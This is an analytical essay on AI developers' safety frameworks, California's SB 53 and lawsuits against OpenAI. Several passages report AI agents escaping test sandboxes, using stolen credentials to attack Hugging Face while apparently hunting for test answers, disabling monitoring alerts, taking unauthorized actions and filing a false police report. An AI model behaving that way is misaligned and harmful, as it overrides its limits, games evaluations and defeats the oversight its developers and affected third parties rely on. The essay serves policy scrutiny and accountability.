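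Other breaches are clearer but minor. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they might have underestimated the model. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them, since outsiders could hardly have found out. It then relaxed the deadline it had missed, explaining that testing every three months led to rushed work. A more serious accusation, that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required, came after California had passed a law on the subject.

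### Do the reasons fit the timing?

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the February rewrite. The first was that it had expected its capability thresholds to be fairly clear, but had found a "zone of ambiguity" in which it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and its results were still ambiguous.

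This reason fits the timing well. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't cross a threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Still, uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a better argument for caution than for dropping a promise to pause. Anthropic had responded to earlier uncertainty by adding safeguards.

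The other two reasons were that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Firstpost also reports that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

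But competition predated 2026. Anthropic says it recognized from the start that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped governments would help by the time it needed them. By 2026, that hope had faded. Because its promise depended on government help, Anthropic should have stated that condition in 2023.

Anthropic was at least open about when it was changing its policy, which was better than quietly lowering the standard. It said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and that it could instead have defined the missing safeguards so loosely that compliance would have been easy.

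Nine months later, in a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a document from the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The older policy defined its research thresholds differently, so it might not have required a pause in November, but it would have required Anthropic to explain why it wasn't pausing.

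Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3. This is a smaller case with even closer timing. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state from the threats it covered. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, excluded sophisticated insiders in general and all state-compromised ones.

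Timing alone can't prove bad faith. Companies wrote these thresholds for models that didn't exist yet, and they learn most about a rule's defects when a model gets close to it, so an honest correction and a convenient retreat would happen at about the same time. The direction of each change is more informative. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite removed a firm limit but added public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite covered more dangers inside the company but added an exception tied to rivals' actions. Both companies now explain more but promise less about when they would stop. Lawyers have their own reasons to prefer that, although Anthropic didn't mention lawsuits in its explanation.

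### When safety delayed a model

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is probably the best example of a framework working as intended. Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to meet its own rule for deploying models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It applied the safeguards before it was sure that its models needed them. Anthropic says the costs were reasonable, so we can't infer from this case what it would do if they weren't.

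OpenAI's handling of Astra took more resources. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI linked its stronger precautions to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. The framework did call for safeguards at the Critical level, but the break-in makes it impossible to tell how much OpenAI would have done because of the framework alone.

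Anthropic also slowed down that summer, after disclosing three incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside security tests of unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, where they had to meet set criteria before going back. Most of the training had resumed by September. Axios reports that Anthropic paused because of the incidents and because it wanted to install better monitoring, and doesn't mention the scaling policy.

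Amodei announced the largest delay on November 30, after Anthropic had given up its promise to pause. He said the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

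Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is awkward for both sides of the argument about version 3.0. Critics had expected the company to do little that would interfere with its business. But the company made the decision voluntarily and can reverse it. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive says the company has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but the current policy has no rule requiring it to do so again.

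Anthropic also plans a shorter waiting period for itself than the one it wants the law to require. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The shorter wait is consistent with the company's view that a careful developer shouldn't hold itself back alone, but it also shows how much of Anthropic's caution depends on rules that bind other developers too.

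Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors reward caution, especially since rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated all weekend. The company faces a harder test in January, when it will decide whether its security and alignment have improved enough to end the delay.

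## What changes when a law makes a company follow its own safety plan?

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has made it illegal for a large frontier developer to break its own published safety framework. A public official can now sue a developer for doing so, which nobody could clearly do before. But each company still writes its own framework and can change it, so its lawyers have good reason to keep the legally binding version vague. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with the law and kept their more detailed promises elsewhere.

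### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the threshold is based on computing power, a capable model trained with less of it could fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027.

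Large developers have five main duties under the act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025):

- Publish a framework that explains, among other things, how the company sets risk thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using models internally.
- Comply with that framework.
- Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarizing the risk assessments done under the framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators.
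- Send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- Report any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The act is about catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if a model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control.

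SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks, about how a developer manages them, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Employees who assess or manage these risks can warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a serious danger or a breach of the act. If the company retaliates, they can sue. Once an employee shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the warning.

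For everything else, only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Amendments cut this maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

A developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause would probably have been lawful under this rule even if the promise had been in its California framework.

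One argument for such a flexible law is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a similar argument from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but she thinks an expert body under government oversight should write them instead of the companies.

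### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, initially differed a lot from SB 53, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two close together. Illinois has enacted a law based on the same ideas, separate from its failed bill to shield developers from lawsuits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus that developers should be required to publish safety frameworks.

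The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

| Law or code | Main duties | Incident deadline | Enforcement | Can victims sue under it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | No |
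| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Attorney general and financial regulator; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| EU Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; publish a summary of the framework; report serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission, under the AI Act; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

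A victim may still have a case where the last column is "no". SB 53 explicitly preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so an injured person can still sue for negligence, for example.

Europe's higher fines don't guarantee that regulators hear about incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reporting duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. It also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

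### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated a model High for cybersecurity for the first time. The model passed the thresholds in all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached High capability, but couldn't rule it out.

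OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework listed several safeguards for models with that rating, including required safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These should catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work while staff are using it.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The allegation has some support in the system card, where OpenAI wrote that it checked internal use only after the fact and that this monitoring wasn't adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

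OpenAI replied that its framework didn't require the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said the model hadn't shown that ability.

The framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risks, but the column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's interpretation still makes some sense, because the autonomy scenario is the risk in that row that misalignment safeguards would address. Another table calls for a misalignment report when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High rating, which would be partly redundant if High hacking ability were enough by itself.

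I think the stricter reading fits the text better. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The forum essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute, also says that a High rating "probably" triggers the safeguards.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this, and it relied on proxy tests and expert judgment instead. Midas pointed out that OpenAI's previous model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. According to the system card, US government testers found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This is a reason for caution, though it doesn't prove the model could run an attack without direction. OpenAI skipped the misalignment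 safeguards because it had no evidence of autonomy, even though it had applied its hacking safeguards on the grounds that it couldn't rule out the danger.

There is no known official finding either way. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

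Google also had room to interpret its own rules. Gallagher describes a February update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". A spokesperson first told Midas that the existing evaluations covered the update, then said that Google had run additional ones. SB 53 requires a report for every "substantially modified" model, but each developer sets out in its own framework how it decides which models qualify.

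### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI designated its new Frontier Governance Framework as the framework that California's SB 53 requires. The legal duty to comply therefore applies most clearly to that document, not to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If Midas made its GPT-5.3-Codex allegation about a model released today, OpenAI could answer that the disputed promise isn't in the Frontier Governance Framework.

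OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Governance Framework describe their top level of hacking ability in almost the same words. The Preparedness Framework classes a model at that level as Critical and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Governance Framework puts the same model in Tier 3 and requires no particular safeguard for that tier. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

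The Governance Framework is broader in other ways. It uses SB 53's scale of harm, while the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Governance Framework also has separate categories for harmful manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and has set no tiers for manipulation.

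According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect that had risk tiers but no binding safeguards, and left its detailed promises in a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Companies can defend this arrangement on the grounds that they would probably publish fewer experimental safety rules if every rule exposed them to penalties. They would also have another reason to underestimate what their models can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe Anthropic's decisions were unreasonable. A legal penalty would add to that pressure.

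The drawback is that the most detailed public promises are in the document that is harder to enforce. The ban on misleading statements partly makes up for this, because it covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general might still have a case. A developer that broke a voluntary promise without making any false statement about it would be harder to hold liable under SB 53.

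In September, Midas accused OpenAI of breaking the newer framework too. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had rated Astra under the Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no loss-of-control category. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance.

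The Governance Framework doesn't clearly promise a published tier for every model, since OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Midas has a better argument under SB 53 itself. OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates loss-of-control risk. If it estimated that risk for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary with the model, and if it didn't, it may have failed to follow its framework.

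### Why the Hugging Face incident didn't count

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't clearly fit any of them.

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in fit? |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No sign of harm on that scale |
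| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The California law's exclusion for safety evaluations appears only in its fourth category of incident and covers tests designed to elicit deception against the developer's controls. That is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing hacking ability and hadn't told its models to leave the test environment. But the state would also have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The state concluded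 that the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

This gap comes partly from the amendments, which limited some reporting categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A developer can therefore lose control of a model in testing, learn something alarming, and have no duty to report it. The act still covers internal use through the framework and the confidential summaries, but a summary of expected risks is a poor substitute for a prompt account of what went wrong.

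Even a reportable incident might not become public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymized annual summary isn't due until January 2027. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, but other developers may have had failures they didn't disclose.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that month that he still considered the law strong. By September, Pho reports, he was calling Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of his broader bill, SB 1047, a mistake. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, but also recommends ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

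### What a $1 million fine can do

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes and the original $10 million maximum in a little over two hours. In Europe, a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $1.2 billion at the same rate. California could seek more than $1 million by proving several violations, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them.

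Bad publicity may worry a developer more than the fine. Because companies must publish their frameworks and reports, outsiders like Midas can compare the two without a subpoena, and the company then has to defend itself in the national press. So far this hasn't had an obvious effect on OpenAI, which faced new allegations seven months after the first. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have had more effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI afterwards asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed.

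A court order that delayed a major model could cost a developer far more than the fine under SB 53. The law mentions injunctions only in its whistleblower provisions. But California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek them against unlawful business practices, and a breach of SB 53 could probably count as one.

Prosecutors can also use laws other than SB 53. The California Attorney General's Office said in September that it was investigating the Hugging Face incident and also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law in general. In November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). SB 53's $1 million cap doesn't limit what a court can order under the older public nuisance law.

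## Can a company's safety promises be used against it in court?

Nobody can make OpenAI carry out its Charter just because the company published it. But someone misled by a safety promise, or harmed when one was broken, may be able to sue under an older law and use the promise as evidence. Judges have long experience with such claims about privacy policies, share offerings and workplace rules, but very little with AI safety frameworks. California's suit against OpenAI, which relies heavily on the company's safety promises, was less than three weeks old in early December 2026.

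### Four ways a promise becomes a claim

Consumer-protection law offers the most direct way to use a company's safety promises against it in court. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive reasonable members of the public. Even a literally true statement can count as fraudulent if it leaves a false impression. When the attorney general sues, the state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. The Federal Trade Commission has used a similar idea since the late 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

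In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes were commercial speech, partly because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy from it. The court rejected an argument similar to one OpenAI could make, that a safety framework isn't an advertisement.

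Investors usually have to prove more. Under the main federal antifraud rule, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, that they relied on it, and that it cost them money. But if a company registers shares for sale to the public and its registration statement contains an important falsehood, buyers can generally recover from the company without showing that anyone there was careless. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so a false claim about safety in its registration statement would be riskier than the same claim in a blog post.

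A promise can also create a duty of care. Normally nobody has to protect a stranger from someone else, but a person who undertakes to provide protection must do so with reasonable care. Under the usual American rule, an injured outsider must also show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty somebody else owed the outsider, or that someone relied on the protection. The rule covers physical harm to people or property.

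The US Supreme Court applied this idea to a lighthouse in *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955). The Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

Few people rely on a developer's safety framework. Someone whose computer an AI agent hacks probably hasn't read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, let alone taken fewer precautions because of it. The promise may also be too narrow. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had studied the safety of silicone for the company that made the implants. California's Supreme Court held that this research didn't give Dow Chemical a duty to the women. A developer could likewise argue that a promise to evaluate a model isn't a promise to protect everyone the model might affect. Doe,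 the woman who reported her stalker to OpenAI, has a better argument, because she warned the company about a particular danger and it replied to her.

A company's own policy can be evidence in an ordinary negligence case. If a developer wrote that dangerous tests need continuous monitoring, a jury may infer that it knew about the danger and thought the precaution was practical. Courts generally don't treat a breach of an internal rule as negligence in itself, since that would penalize companies for setting unusually high standards for themselves. If the company followed its policy, the policy can also help its defense.

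Under the rules of evidence, however, a plaintiff generally can't use safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. OpenAI could therefore tighten its testing after the Hugging Face break-in without creating that kind of evidence against itself.

### When vague words are a defense

A company accused of deception often argues first that its words were too vague to be false. Lawyers call such language puffery. The usual test is whether a reasonable person would understand the words as a factual claim specific enough to check.

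Shareholders of the health insurer Cigna sued over general statements about its integrity and its commitment to following regulations. A federal appeals court ruled against them in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) because reasonable investors wouldn't rely on such generic statements. Investors could more reasonably have relied on a specific claim, such as that Cigna had passed a particular inspection.

Statements about OpenAI vary just as widely. The second, third and fourth examples below come from the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), and the last is California's paraphrase of what OpenAI told the public.

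| Statement | Could a court check it? |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | Probably not, although it borrows a legal term |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Hardly |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Only loosely; most people would expect some exaggeration |
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Partly, by comparing it with the protections that OpenAI describes |
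| OpenAI keeps constant watch over tests of experimental models | Yes |

Promises about the future are harder to classify, because a company that breaks one may have honestly intended to keep it. The promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or if the wording suggests that a planned safeguard already exists. In safety frameworks, a sentence such as "we monitor our agents" can describe either a working system or an aim.

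### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. According to California, about 1,200 agents used a message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Boone reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to their test. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

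Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

The deception claim compares what OpenAI told the public with what it did. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly promised robust monitoring and sandboxes (sealed test environments) strong enough to keep models from doing damage outside. The state alleges that OpenAI instead ignored or missed signs for weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and continuing tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the case, reports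 that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to build the continuous monitoring called for by one of those policies, the public Preparedness Framework.

California also objects that OpenAI removes from its experimental models the safeguards it includes in released ones. There can be a good reason to do this, because testers can't measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But removing the safeguards makes containment and monitoring more important, and those are the protections OpenAI allegedly exaggerated.

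Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI allegedly admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, which would leave about two thirds undisclosed. The total doesn't show how serious they were, since an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a health database might each count once.

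If the state is right, some of the other incidents were serious. The state describes attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign governments' health databases. In another case, agents allegedly gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI.

The deception claim still has weaknesses. Consumers who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks have probably never read about OpenAI's sandboxes, so the company can argue that its statements about the sandboxes were unlikely to mislead them. The state may do better arguing that business customers were misled, since they have more reason to care about a supplier's security. The exact wording will matter too, because a company whose monitoring missed an attack can still truthfully say that it monitors its models, but not that it monitors them continuously if it doesn't.

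The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's promises. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone with an internet-connected computer. OpenAI could answer that the attacks hit particular organizations, not the public as a whole, and that tests it has already stopped or changed can't be a continuing nuisance.

California is asking for penalties, changed practices and surrendered profits, as well as restitution, which is the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly. The profits may be hard to identify because the tests were internal and OpenAI earns its money from released products. A detailed order about how OpenAI may test its models could affect the company more than giving up those profits.

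OpenAI's public reply has mostly been about what it did after the incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a spokesperson listed a technical report, an independent report, notices to affected organizations, stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing misaligned behavior. OpenAI has also complained that the state singled it out over a problem common to every major lab. That could help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it's a poor answer to the deception claim, which is about whether OpenAI told the truth about its own precautions.

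### Is SB 53 part of the case?

California doesn't appear to be suing under SB 53. The title page of its complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance section of the Civil Code, and Smalley and Xinhua report no other claims. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other statutes.

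There are good reasons to rely on the older laws rather than SB 53. The state had already concluded that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and the Preparedness Framework isn't the document OpenAI has named as its framework under that law. Deception law applies to misleading statements in any document.

The older law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But the difference may not matter, because the total depends mostly on how many violations the court finds.

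### What counts as one violation?

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two defendants, each violation would therefore cost $5,000. These are some ways a court could count them:

| One violation is | Number | Total penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action the agents took in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
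| Each Californian whom OpenAI misled, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

At its third-quarter rate of revenue, OpenAI takes in $400,000 in about five minutes and $5 billion in about six and a half weeks.

Counting violations by victim suits a deception claim best, because the wrong is misleading people. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court held that the number of violations should depend on the number of victims, not on how many false statements the seller made to each one. Courts have also counted misleading communications. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, a California judge found about 275,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each, or roughly $344 million. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million in 2022.

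California would still need evidence that OpenAI's statements reached a million people. Very few Californians have read the Preparedness Framework, though many more may have seen an interview or news story about OpenAI's safety practices. Judges can also impose less than the maximum penalty, and they consider how serious and deliberate the violations were and what the company can afford. The $5 billion figure is better read as an illustration of how much the counting method matters than as a forecast.

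### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, before the Hugging Face incident. Its case is about ChatGPT, which millions of Floridians use, so the state can more easily connect the company's statements to the people they may have misled. Florida disputes OpenAI's claims about parental controls in the first numbered paragraph of its complaint.

The Florida Attorney General describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, as well as posts about using it to manage health care. The state objects that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or invent information. Because this is a claim about omission, Florida doesn't have to prove that every sentence in the advertisements was false. OpenAI might reply that it warns users elsewhere. The court would then have to decide whether those warnings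 were enough.

Florida also quotes OpenAI's mission and its 2015 promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". These passages are probably better evidence of motive than of deception. Someone who subscribed to ChatGPT in 2026 is unlikely to have done so because OpenAI had once been purely a nonprofit. The assurances to parents are more promising for the state, since a parent could easily rely on them when deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT.

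Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he decided which ChatGPT features went ahead and approved the deceptive conduct. If a court accepts that theory, executives will have a personal reason to be careful about what their companies promise. Florida's maximum penalty per violation is four times California's, but the state must show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

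### The nonprofits' suit over executives' warnings

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits mostly accept what the companies have said about the dangers and argue that the companies should therefore have to stop. California, by contrast, accuses OpenAI of making its work sound safer than it was.

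Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes years of warnings from AI company leaders. In 2015 Altman said AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Musk has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". The nonprofit plaintiffs also cite a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They agree with these warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

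These quotations are evidence that the companies knew about the risks, which makes it hard for them to call a disaster unforeseeable. But the warnings are opinions about an uncertain future and don't prove that any particular project is unlawful. The nonprofits also cite more concrete evidence from recent incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

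Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the practice cost them money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. Public Citizen and the other plaintiffs may therefore meet it, but they can't rely on the cost of the lawsuit itself.

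The requested order would be a bigger obstacle. California judges can decline a case under this law if it would require them to manage a complicated area of policy that legislators or regulators could handle better. Deciding whether five companies may keep developing frontier AI seems to require that. A judge might be more willing to consider a narrower order, such as one barring a specific kind of test until the developer fixes its containment.

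### Will companies promise less?

If two developers have equally poor monitoring, but one has published a claim that it watches its agents continuously and the other has published nothing, only the first is open to a deception claim about its monitoring. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both to say as little as possible. The nonprofits' suit gives companies a similar reason to stop warning about AI. OpenAI's disclosures about its own failures have also become evidence against it. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

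Nike's experience suggests that the concern is realistic. After losing in California's Supreme Court in 2002, Nike decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report. It settled the case in 2003, and in 2005 it published a new report and a list of its suppliers' factories. The gap in publishing lasted only a few years, but that may be because labor activists kept up their pressure.

There's no comparable evidence yet for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had weakened important commitments before California and the nonprofits sued, and they gave reasons other than lawsuits. A company can also prefer vague language because it wants freedom to change its plans, so a vaguer framework next year wouldn't prove that lawsuits caused the change.

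Disclosure laws limit what a company can leave unsaid. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, although they can keep it vague. Securities law puts stronger pressure on Anthropic to disclose risks. The nonprofits quote its warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry can cover. If Anthropic left an important risk out of its registration statement to avoid helping the nonprofits, its shareholders could sue it instead.

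A large customer, such as a bank or hospital, may also refuse to buy a model unless the developer signs a contract with detailed security terms, which the customer can then enforce. But customers mainly bargain to protect themselves, so they have less reason to negotiate about internal experiments like the one that reached Hugging Face. The public may also never see the contract.

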